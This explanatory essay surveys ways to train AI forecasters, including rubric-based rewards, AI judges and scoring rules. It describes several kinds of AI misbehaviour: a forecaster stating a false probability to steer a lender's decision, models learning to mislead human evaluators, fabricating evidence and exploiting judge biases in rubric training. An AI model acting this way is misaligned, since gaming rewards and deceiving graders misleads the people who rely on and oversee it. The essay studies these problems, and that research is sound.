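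A warning is often more useful when it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. The paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to give up a real answer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If that assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, a second copy of the AI could judge whether showing people the answer would do harm, without changing the answer.

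Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose limiting the AI to a short list of safe answers. A forecaster that gives only a probability already comes close to this, and it has far less opportunity to persuade readers than one that publishes a rationale. But in the airline example, a single number was enough to change the outcome.

### Questions about each possible response

Another approach is to ask a separate question for each way people might respond. The lender asks how likely Calder Air is to be flying if the lender extends the loan, and how likely if it refuses. If the forecast affects the airline only through that decision, it can't change either probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that each question then has exactly one correct answer. Asking separate questions also helps with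 forecasts that defeat themselves, such as a warning of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so to few cases.

However, the forecaster can now gain by influencing the decision. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work fits Calder Air well. Suppose the airline has a 50% chance of survival if the lender extends the loan and 25% if it insists on a merger, and the lender will choose whichever option looks better. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the lender extends the loan. If the forecaster instead claims that an extension gives only a 20% chance, the lender chooses the merger, and the honest 25% forecast for the merger has a better expected score of 0.19. Nobody tests the false 20%, because the lender never extends the loan.

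Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out this kind of problem in general, and they propose two ways around it. One is to pay the forecaster based on how well the decision turns out for the lender, with a small bonus for accuracy. The lender must then specify exactly what it values. For an AI model, this would also bring back a direct reward for the consequences of its forecasts.

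Their other solution removes the event's own unpredictability, q(1 − q), from the score and leaves only the forecaster's error, (p − q)². If n similar cases received the same forecast f and the event happened in a share p̂ of them, an unbiased estimate of that error is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

In this section's first example, the expected value of this estimate would be 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the honest forecast would do better. But the method needs at least two comparable cases for every response that occurs, and Calder Air is the only case of its kind.

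The lender could also choose at random now and then, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Hudson objects that decision-makers often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, even rarely, and that using very small probabilities of taking it would require enormous amounts of training data.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters the same conditional questions and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one forecaster gives the false 20% for extending the loan and a rival gives the true 50%. The lender acts on the more favorable forecast for each option and extends the loan. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than the rival's, so on average the liar loses 0.09 points and the rival gains 0.09. Steering the lender towards a more predictable option doesn't help either forecaster,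 because it improves both Brier scores equally.

Hudson proves that with this kind of zero-sum scoring, if all forecasters know the true probabilities, the lender gets its preferred option in every equilibrium, along with honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, no other kind achieves this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

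In the toy experiment, competition kept the model from becoming manipulative and improved its accuracy and the decision-maker's results. When a model had already learned to manipulate, having it compete against a different prediction of its own removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training it without the incentive to manipulate.

Competition works only if the questions cover the possible responses in enough detail. Without conditional questions, a forecaster whom everyone reads could still gain by moving the event's probability away from a rival's forecast. In the first airline example, if this forecaster predicts 1, the rival predicts 0.5, and the lenders react only to the forecast of 1, the true probability becomes 0.8. The error penalty is 0.04 for the forecast of 1 and 0.09 for the rival's. Hudson's theorem also assumes that all forecasters have the same information, although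 separately built models usually don't.

### Training without a stake in the result

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the effects of a model's own forecasts out of its training altogether. The model learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may add what happened after a forecast's release to the data for a future training run, but they may never use it to reward the current model. They also may not choose between saved versions of the model based on how accurate each version's released forecasts proved. These restrictions rule out both a live reward for published forecasts and the selection pressure Hudson describes.

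The model can still predict its own influence. For Calder Air, it would estimate the airline's chances under each forecast it might release and find that only 0.5 would still be accurate once released. When several forecasts would be accurate, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses between them by explicit rules. The program could release the 10% forecast because a bank run is harmful. Someone still has to decide which outcome is better, but people can inspect that decision in the program's rules, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in the model.

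Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare at every level of training loss and that training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. They don't yet provide a complete algorithm for preparing the data, and their guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse an honest forecast or agents that use the predictor as a component.

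## Rewarding the quality of the reasoning

If a grader marks the Calder Air forecast on 1 March and never learns what happened, the model can't raise its mark by frightening the lenders or editing a flight-tracking page. The grader can't tell whether 70% was the right number, but can check much of the work behind it. For example, the grader can check whether the accounts the model cites exist and belong to the right airline, whether the model counted three articles repeating one rumour as three reports, and whether it raised its forecast by 20 points after a search that found nothing new.

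DeepForecaster is the most detailed attempt to train a forecaster this way. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, using only marks from an AI judge as the reward and no outcomes.

### Dividing the research into segments

Most AI agents work in a loop known as ReAct, in which they reason, call a tool, read the result and reason again. Every step is added to one transcript. After dozens of searches, the transcript is full of outdated and repeated material, and a grader has to give a single mark to all of it.

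DeepForecaster has an extra tool called "fold". When a line of inquiry has produced something useful or stopped being productive, the model uses it to write a structured summary called its belief state. The summary contains the model's current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence so far, a history of its searches and a list of what to look up next. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and the summary. Each stretch of work between two folds is a segment, which the judge can grade separately.

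In one example, the model had to forecast on 2 September 2026 whether the soup company Campbell's would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 per share the next day. Over four segments, it found that analysts expected 39 or 40 cents and had been lowering their estimates, and it settled on a probability of 34%. Early on, it also mistakenly reasoned that holiday soup sales would help the quarter, which had ended on 2 August. The belief state it carried into the last segment did not include this mistake. A judge who grades each segment can penalize only the segment that contains the mistake.

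### Fifteen criteria and a veto

The judge is another language model, GLM-5.2. It reads the question, the searches and reasoning in the segment, and the belief states before and after. It marks them against a rubric called SEIPH, after its five parts.

| Part | What the judge checks | A possible fault in the Calder Air research |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches look for facts that could change the forecast, cover the main uncertainties and stop when results repeat | Ten searches on the airline's history and none on its loan |
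| Evidence | Sources are authoritative, current, relevant and independent of one another | One rumour in three newspapers counted three times |
| Inference | The model separates facts from assumptions, considers a competing scenario and explains how the evidence leads to the outcome | "It survived the last crisis, so it will survive this one" |
| Probability | The number follows from the evidence, has a sensible starting point and changes in proportion to what is new | A jump from 70% to 90% without a reason |
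| History | The belief state is faithful to the research, keeps conflicting evidence and helps with the next segment | A summary that omits the one warning of insolvency |

Each part has three criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The score for part d is the sum of its points divided by six, and the segment's overall score U is the average of the five parts:

z_d = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 6

U = (z_S + z_E + z_I + z_P + z_H) / 5.

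A segment that earns 5, 4, 3, 4 and 6 points scores 22 out of 30, so U is 0.73. If there is no belief state to grade, the judge skips History and the program averages the other four parts.

Some faults override the score. They are fabricated or untraceable facts, a belief state that distorts the research, drift to a different question or date, use of a leaked outcome, and invalid probabilities. The gate G is 0 if the judge finds any of these and 1 otherwise, and the reward is

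r = G·U − (1 − G).

A valid segment therefore gets a reward between 0 and 1, and a segment with a serious fault gets −1. Suppose an invented figure would raise the score from 0.73 to 0.83 if the judge missed it. If the judge catches it with probability q, the expected reward is 0.83(1 − q) − q, so inventing the figure increases the expected reward only if q is below about 5.5%.

The folding leaves a gap in this protection. Because the program has deleted the earlier sources, the judge is instructed to accept the inherited belief state as valid context and not to infer fabrication from missing sources. If the judge misses an invented figure once, that figure can serve as evidence in every later segment.

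The instructions do guard against some other tricks. The judge must not reward length, self-praise, rubric vocabulary or the number of searches, or make its own forecast. A model can also earn full marks for keeping its probability unchanged when it has found nothing new, which removes an incentive for pointless updates. However, the rubric accepts market odds as a starting point for a probability, so a model could do well on that part by staying close to the market price and explaining why.

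### Training and results

The model first learned to use the fold tool by imitating 4,730 example segments covering 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 screened the examples for fabrications and mismatched dates, but they were not selected by whether the forecast proved right. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 680 further questions, which resolved only after training ended, so it could search the live web without finding the answers.

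For each update, the model researched each of five questions four times. Attempts averaged about 4.7 segments, so the 680 questions produced roughly 13,000 marks, compared with the 680 outcomes they would have produced.

Chai and colleagues trained one version with GRPO and another with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. PPO then reinforces actions that receive higher rewards than the critic predicted, and limits how much each update can change the model. GRPO instead compares the four attempts at the same question, and usually divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. That division caused overconfidence in the outcome-based studies, but it should do less harm here because the judge's marks don't depend on how the event turned out.

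These results are for versions of the same model. The market comparison gives the Brier scores of the two versions with one mark per attempt.

| Version | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) | Correct side of 50%, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ReAct | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| PPO, one mark per attempt | 0.197 | 0.238 | 65.1% |
| GRPO, one mark per attempt | 0.179 | 0.162 | 73.8% |
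| Untrained, with folding | Not tested | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| Folding and imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Folding, imitation and PPO, one mark per segment | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Folding, imitation and GRPO, one mark per segment | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| Market price | Not given | 0.134 | 81.7% |

Rubric training with PPO lowered the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.192 to 0.151. On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before PPO. Folding alone lowered the score from 0.221 to 0.193, imitation lowered it to 0.162, and PPO lowered it by another 0.015, to 0.147. If the forecasts of two versions typically differ by 0.2, the gap between their Brier scores on 126 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.013, so PPO's improvement on Polymarket could be luck. The gap on ForecastBench is about four standard errors by the same calculation, although related questions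 would make it less certain.

The results were less favorable to PPO on a third test, FutureX, which collects questions about the following week. The PPO version got 81.1% of the simplest questions right, the same as the version trained by imitation alone. The GRPO version got 82.9% right and also did better on the next level of difficulty.

The PPO version had a better Brier score than several much larger models on both main tests. On ForecastBench, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.175 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. But those models didn't have the fold tool, which had improved Qwen before any training, and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort. The judge, also without folding, scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions. A grader may therefore be able to train a model to forecast better than the grader itself. This would be an important result if it held up with equal tools.

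Some of the improvement may come from reading market prices, which the model looked up in both of the corrections that Chai and colleagues describe in detail. It first gave Airbnb's share price a 98% chance of reaching $188 in a certain week, because it had found a recent high of $189.33. It lowered this to 45% after finding that only prices after the market's creation counted and that traders favored "no". In the other case, it raised the chance that a television episode would contain the word "leprechaun" from 4% to 95% after finding that a main character was half leprechaun and that the market price was high. Both final forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but there may be no market price to look up for Calder Air.

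The tests also cover only short horizons. The Polymarket questions resolved the next day, and the ForecastBench results cover questions that resolved within about two and a half weeks. The main attraction of reasoning rewards is that a judge could grade forecasts about the next nine months as quickly as forecasts about the next day, but nobody has yet checked whether a model trained this way forecasts such distant events well.

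### One mark or several

PPO made the model worse when each attempt received a single mark. The trained model called 65.1% of the Polymarket questions correctly, down from 69.8% before training, a difference of six questions. Chai and colleagues conclude that marking by segment makes rubric training effective. The GRPO results fit that conclusion less well, because GRPO with one mark per attempt scored 0.162 on Polymarket and 0.179 on ForecastBench, almost as good as the 0.160 and 0.176 with marking by segment.

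The versions marked by segment had also learned from the imitation examples first, while the versions with one mark per attempt started from the untrained model. The better PPO result could therefore come from the denser marks, the better starting point or both.

Neither the main text nor the appendix compares the rubric with an outcome reward. Training a version of the same model on the outcomes of the same 680 questions would have provided that comparison. They also include no test for gaming, such as having people or a different AI judge grade the trained model's work to see whether it still scores well.

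The reasoning grew from 32,700 tokens per attempt before rubric training to 38,000 with PPO and 41,200 with GRPO, which may be a warning sign. The extra text could be careful analysis, or it could give the judge more to approve of despite the instruction to ignore length. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last belief states, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

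The PPO version's results are more encouraging. It made 26 Polymarket forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and all 26 were right. A model that had only learned to get high scores from the judge would be unlikely to do that, though with so few questions, luck may have helped.

### Faulty reasoning and correct forecasts

Chai and colleagues justify leaving out outcomes with a study of leading AI agents. They checked the reasoning in 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions by hand, looking for errors such as overstating evidence or treating a forecast as a search for an existing answer. The agents predicted the correct outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. The researchers infer that outcomes can't be used to detect faulty reasoning.

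The same result can also be evidence against the error labels. If attempts with these errors are just as accurate as attempts without them, a reward that removes the errors may not improve the forecasts. A rubric could then train a model to avoid things that only look bad to a careful reader.

The study is too small to show which of these readings is right. Suppose half the attempts contained errors, about 70% of all forecasts were correct and all 150 attempts were independent. The standard error of the difference in accuracy would then be about 7.5 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points. The uncertainty is larger than this because the attempts share only 30 outcomes and so are not independent.

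The result may also be due to the use of accuracy as the measure. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so it treats 55% and 95% alike. An agent that overstates its evidence may still pick the right side, but with too much confidence. The training results fit this explanation, since PPO with segments improved the Brier score on Polymarket while accuracy stayed almost the same. If so, comparing the Brier scores of the 150 attempts would be more informative than counting how many were right.

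### When a mark can replace an outcome

There is a mathematical case for marking segments. Let R be the final outcome reward, and let Vₖ be its expected value before segment k and Vₖ₊₁ its expected value afterwards. Let zₖ be the direction that makes the actions in the segment more likely. An update based on the outcome uses

zₖ(R − Vₖ),

and an update based on an ideal mark uses

zₖ(Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ).

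The two are equal on average, because Vₖ₊₁ is by definition the average of R given everything up to the end of the segment. But the ideal mark removes the noise from whatever happens later. Chai and colleagues prove that it lowers the variance of the update by

E[‖zₖ‖² · Var(R | history through segment k)].

Suppose the expected reward for the Calder Air forecast is −0.23 before a segment and −0.21 after it, when the model has reached the correct probability of 0.7. The ideal mark for the segment is then +0.02, whether or not the airline survives. If the mark is based on the final reward instead, the segment gets +0.14 if the airline survives (a final reward of −0.09) and −0.26 if it fails (a final reward of −0.49). These marks average to +0.02 only over many similar cases.

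The theorem assumes that the marks are calibrated, meaning that each equals the change in expected reward, Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ. The paper presents this as a theoretical target. SEIPH instead measures how well the model did the work, from 0 to 1. A search that uncovers a hidden debt can make the airline's future harder to predict and so lower the expected reward, as happened with reward redistribution. A calibrated judge would give that search a negative mark, while SEIPH would probably give it a high one.

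Like the network in reward redistribution, a calibrated judge would have to forecast well, but DeepForecaster's judge has instructions not to forecast. If the judge used the model's own probability instead, a forecast of 99% would look better than one of 70% because its expected penalty would be smaller.

Chai and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect marks. For a single segment, the marks still give a better estimate of the update if their typical error is smaller than the reduction in the standard deviation. Chai and colleagues don't measure this error for SEIPH. Over many segments, a consistent bias matters more, as it does with market prices. In the example, the outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.183. If a judge's marks are always 0.05 too high for a certain kind of segment, the average outcome reward becomes more accurate than the marks after about 14 independent forecasts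 (0.183² / 0.05²).

### Comparing the judge with people

One way to check a judge is to compare its marks with people's. Yang and colleagues did this for Prophet Arena, a live test that uses a judge to evaluate models but not to train them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, marks each rationale from 1 to 5 for its choice of sources, the evidence it extracts, how it combines that evidence, how well the reasoning supports the final probability, and how it treats uncertainty. Its prompt includes one example marked by a human expert. The people in the study marked 170 rationales with the same rubric, without seeing which model had written them or the judge's marks.

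The human and AI marks differed by 0.37 to 0.44 points on average, depending on the criterion, and over 94% were within one point of each other. Chance could produce similar agreement, because the scale has only five steps and most of the models' average marks lie between 3 and 4. Two graders who gave 3 or 4 at random would differ by 0.5 on average and would always be within one point. Yang and colleagues don't correct for this. The marks do vary more on some criteria. For combining evidence, the models' averages range from 2.29 to 4.14, so the judge is probably not just giving the same mark every time.

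The judge did not obviously favor its own model, since Claude Sonnet 4 came eighth of 11. But its agreement with people shows only that it applies the rubric as they would, not that high marks go with accurate forecasts. People and AI models may be persuaded by the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues prompted models to set out their reasoning in more detail for the judge, the models' Brier scores barely changed.

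### Rubrics found by search

People wrote both of these rubrics, but Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, searches for rubrics automatically. Machine Heart's *Echo*, from March 2026, describes a package that includes a model called EchoZ-1.0, a public leaderboard and a training method called "Train-on-Future". The system writes questions about events that haven't happened yet and rewards the reasoning before the questions resolve. Echo's Automated Rubric Search evaluates that reasoning on dozens of dimensions, according to BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster*, and uses different rubrics for different fields, such as politics.

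How the search chooses between rubrics matters more than how many dimensions they have. It could keep the rubrics whose high-scoring forecasts later prove accurate. Outcomes would then determine what counts as good reasoning, although each forecast could be graded before its own outcome was known. If the search keeps rubrics that another model rates as sensible, nothing ensures that they reward accuracy. ohsem.me, which relays the company's statements, mentions criteria for "outcome alignment" as well as reasoning structure. That could mean outcomes help select the rubrics, or only that they form part of the score.

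### Adding marks to the outcome reward

A trainer could also use both signals. Lee and colleagues propose adding rewards for reasoning to outcome rewards, so that lucky guesses are rewarded less. An AI judge could grade the reasoning. To make the judge more reliable, forecasting experts would compare pairs of rationales, and the trainer would teach a reward model to predict their preferences. Lee and colleagues haven't tested this proposal or said how much weight the grades should have.

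The weight given to the reasoning marks makes a large difference. In the Calder Air example from the first section, each mark out of 10 could add 0.05 to an answer's outcome reward. If the airline is flying in December, the answer based on its cash and debts then earns the most, 0.31, and the one based on a single press report falls behind it with 0.19. But if the airline is grounded, the answer that took a rumour as fact still ranks first, with 0.16. At 0.15 per mark, the answer based on cash and debts ranks first in both cases, and the outcome has little influence on the ranking.

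Adding marks can also undo the protection of a proper scoring rule. If the mark depends only on the research, honesty remains the best policy, because the bonus is the same for every probability the model could state. But a grader may find confident answers more impressive. Suppose the mark m(f) rises with the stated probability f. With a weight of w per mark, the model then does best by maximizing

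−(f − p)² + w·m(f),

where p is the true probability. If an answer gains one mark for every 0.2 added to f, and w is 0.05, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 0.7 is 0.825.

Lee and colleagues also suggest asking the model related questions. A model that understands an election should be able to predict who will lead the polls in October and whether two candidates will form an alliance, as well as who will win. For Calder Air, the trainer could ask whether the lender will extend the loan and whether summer bookings will rise. A model that guessed the main answer would be less likely to get these right. The trainer could write these questions on the forecast date or later, once it is clear which events influenced the outcome.

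### Grading with hindsight

Once a question has resolved, a grader can compare the model's reasoning with what happened. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 345 resolved questions built for this purpose. It evaluates forecasters and has not been used to train them. For each question, one AI agent collects evidence after the resolution and writes a causal explanation of the outcome. Another agent turns the explanation into a graph of dated events, with arrows from causes to effects and an estimate of how strongly each event pushed towards the outcome.

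The forecaster receives these as replayed questions and draws its own graph for each. The main score for its reasoning is key-event recall, the share of the five most important events in the hindsight graph that also appear in the forecaster's graph. Two events match only if their descriptions are similar and their dates are within seven days of each other. A second measure, source precision, is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the hindsight evidence.

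Across six models, forecasters recovered only 4.9% of key events without searching, 9.8% with searching and 14.4% when the forecast date was one day before resolution. The strict matching rule explains part of the low recall. Another likely reason is that the hindsight graph can include events from after the forecast date, which the forecaster would have had to predict to within a week. Drawing a graph didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Models that could search picked the right answer 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one.

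Chi and colleagues found that correct forecasts had higher key-event recall and source precision than incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence for the quality of the reasoning than it seems, because the agent that writes the reference explanation already knows the outcome. If Calder Air fails, the explanation will emphasize its debts and weak bookings. A forecaster that listed those problems in March would match more key events and would also have been more likely to predict failure.

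Hindsight grading would bring back the delay if used as a training reward, although trainers could avoid this by using replayed questions. It would also bring back some of the luck. If a sudden rise in fuel prices grounds the airline in October, a forecaster that carefully examined the loan would get little credit, and less than one that happened to mention fuel.

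## Whether convincing reasoning is accurate reasoning

Rewarding reasoning can improve forecasts only if well-graded rationales tend to come with accurate probabilities. Training a model on the grades may weaken that link. Suppose accurate forecasts tend to have long rationales because careful forecasters write more. A grader who prefers long rationales would then favor accurate forecasts, until a model learned to write more without taking more care. Studies of existing forecasts can therefore show whether grades predict accuracy, but only a training experiment can show whether they still do after a model is trained on them.

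### Sixty patterns in 55,463 forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which people gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as the resumption of six-party talks with North Korea. Many also wrote rationales for their forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the tournament data to test whether an AI grader can recognize accurate forecasts from their rationales. It includes each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if that rationale had at least ten words, for a total of 55,463 forecasts.

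OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every rationale from 0 to 2 on each of sixty reasoning patterns, such as deriving a base rate from past cases, citing only evidence that supports a favored outcome, and expressing near-certainty. Scoring the whole archive cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely occurred and combined the rest into one grade, with weights fitted to the forecasts' accuracy. They tested the grade on forecasts not used in the fitting.

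The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, which partly adjusts for question difficulty. The grade's correlation with this measure was 0.19, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season of at least ten questions was 0.51. Older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words, reached 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for season averages.

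GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so the model could have marked down rationales for forecasts that turned out to be wrong. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to an experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's knowledge cutoff. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so memory of the outcomes explains little of the result.

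A harder problem is that GPT-4o's input included the probability as well as the rationale. For single forecasts, agreement between the rationale and the forecast had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight. GPT-4o could score both partly from the probability. Some of the 0.19 may therefore reflect how plausible the probability looked rather than how good the reasoning was.

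### Why one forecast shows so little

A correlation of 0.19 sounds too weak to train on, but the luck in single outcomes would keep the figure low even for an excellent grader. Suppose differences in skill account for a share s of the variation in measured accuracy, and luck for the rest. If a grade has a correlation of ρ with skill, its correlation with measured accuracy is

r = ρ√s.

If s is 10%, even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32, on single forecasts. Averaging each forecaster's results over 25 independent questions divides the variance from luck by 25, leaving 10 parts skill to 3.6 parts luck instead of 10 to 90. Skill then accounts for 74% of the variance, and a perfect grader would reach 0.86. A grader with ρ = 0.6 would reach 0.19 on single forecasts and 0.51 on forecasters, matching the published figures. The 10% and the 25 questions are invented,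 but the example shows that a fairly good grader could produce both results.

Other predictors are limited in the same way. Karvetski and colleagues compared their grade with each forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. For single forecasts, the grade had an average correlation of 0.16 and the past record 0.13, so one rationale was at least as informative as a season of results. For forecasters' overall accuracy, the past record was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55 for the grade.

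The higher figure for forecasters also has a weakness as a guide to training, because it comes from comparing different people, some careful and some careless. The answers that GRPO compares all come from one model and may differ much less in quality. A grader that can tell a diligent person from a lazy one may not be able to rank eight similar rationales about Calder Air, and the tournament data contain no such comparison.

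### Picking the best of sixteen

The grades were much more useful for identifying weak rationales than for ranking good ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade, the lowest group's Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's were 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

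Suppose a model writes 16 forecasts for Calder Air and a program keeps the one with the highest grade. If grades follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy also rises in a straight line with the grade, the expected gain is the correlation multiplied by this number:

0.19 × 1.77 = 0.34

0.07 × 1.77 = 0.12

Both gains are in standard deviations of measured accuracy. The first is for the AI grade, and the second is for a grader with a correlation of only 0.07, the correlation human raters achieved in the same tournament. A gain of 0.34 is larger than it looks, because luck causes most of the variation in measured accuracy. If skill accounts for 10% of the variance, the gain equals about one standard deviation of skill.

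But even 0.34 is optimistic, because accuracy did not rise in a straight line with the grade. The highest-graded of 16 forecasts falls in the top ninth of all grades about 85% of the time, and in that range a higher grade brings hardly any extra accuracy. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the bottom third of grades, and choosing the highest-graded of three forecasts already does that 96% of the time. If accuracy rose in a straight line, going from three forecasts to 16 would roughly double the gain, from 0.16 to 0.34, but the tournament data suggest that it would add much less.

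Karvetski and colleagues ran a similar test on real forecasts. They took the first 30 on each question and kept the 10 or 20 with the highest grades. The median of those was hardly more accurate than the median of all 30. Selecting forecasters by the average quality of their reasoning worked better.

This suggests that a reasoning reward would help most early in training, while the model still makes obvious mistakes, and would eventually stop helping. It also supports using the grader mainly to reject bad work, as DeepForecaster's penalty for fabricated facts does.

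### What human raters reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5. They used a checklist from the tournament's training course of recommended practices, such as looking for comparable past cases, using statistical models and identifying the key players. Karvetski and colleagues compared 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales, with the AI grade. They repeated the comparison with data from the 2025 experiment.

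| Data and grader | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI grade | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Tournament, human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, AI grade | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2025 experiment, human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Length explains much of what the tournament's raters liked. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, while length had a correlation of −0.03 with forecast accuracy. The raters recognized most good and bad features correctly, preferring facts and concrete reasoning to gut feeling and vague generalities, but they gave these features the wrong weights. When Karvetski and colleagues considered all the features together, length had the largest weight in the human ratings. Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, but the raters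 almost ignored it. The features' weights in the ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with their weights in predicting accuracy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, who saw the rationale without the probability. They also disagreed a lot, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two people's ratings of the same rationales. Using more raters would average out the disagreement, but not a preference for length that most of them share.

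The 2025 experiment makes human judgment look better. It had 3,143 forecasters and 24 questions with numerical answers. Participants rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts, and these ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the AI grade did. Length was again the feature most closely related to the ratings, at 0.53. The questions, people and rating scale all differed from the tournament's, so it's unclear which of these changes explains the better result.

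Rubrics for AI judges often don't specify how to weight their criteria, too. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges the exact results of two answers on five criteria and told them not to name a winner if each answer was better on some criterion. Six models that answered without step-by-step reasoning still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions ruled out majority voting. Models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but reasoning can't supply a weight that the rubric omits. In forecasting, the missing weights can come from past outcomes, as they did for the sixty patterns.

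### Training against an AI judge

None of the tournament's forecasters was trying to please GPT-4o, but a model trained on a judge's scores will learn to produce whatever that judge overvalues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this early with human evaluators. After training based on human approval, the models were better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Experiments from 2026 use AI judges, which makes it possible to follow the process at each training step.

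In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded some training runs, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, graded the others. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly received credit.

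| Training judge | Medical: new credits that all three checkers rejected | Science: new credits that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own scores kept rising while the model's test results fell.

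The undeserved credits went to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, implied a claim without stating it, or discussed a related topic instead of the required point. Suppose a rubric requires a forecaster to state when Calder Air's loan falls due and what will happen if the lender refuses to extend it. A careless judge might give full marks to an answer that only mentions the loan.

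A stronger judge reduced these errors, but the rubric had gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the original medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and it's harder to list every way an answer can mislead than to list what it should contain.

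The judges without a rubric are also AI models, and their overall impressions may be wrong. Still, the result suggests a likely failure in forecasting. A model could learn to mention a base rate, a competing scenario and the lender in every rationale, and still misjudge how much each matters.

### How quickly a model finds a bias

A judge's exact biases are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting known biases. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a phrase of blessing. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tracked its score with and without the bonus.

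In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, a medical test, where the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge, and 36.1 after training with the biased one. The large bonus produced a stronger effect than most natural biases would, but the experiment shows how a model can learn to exploit a biased judge.

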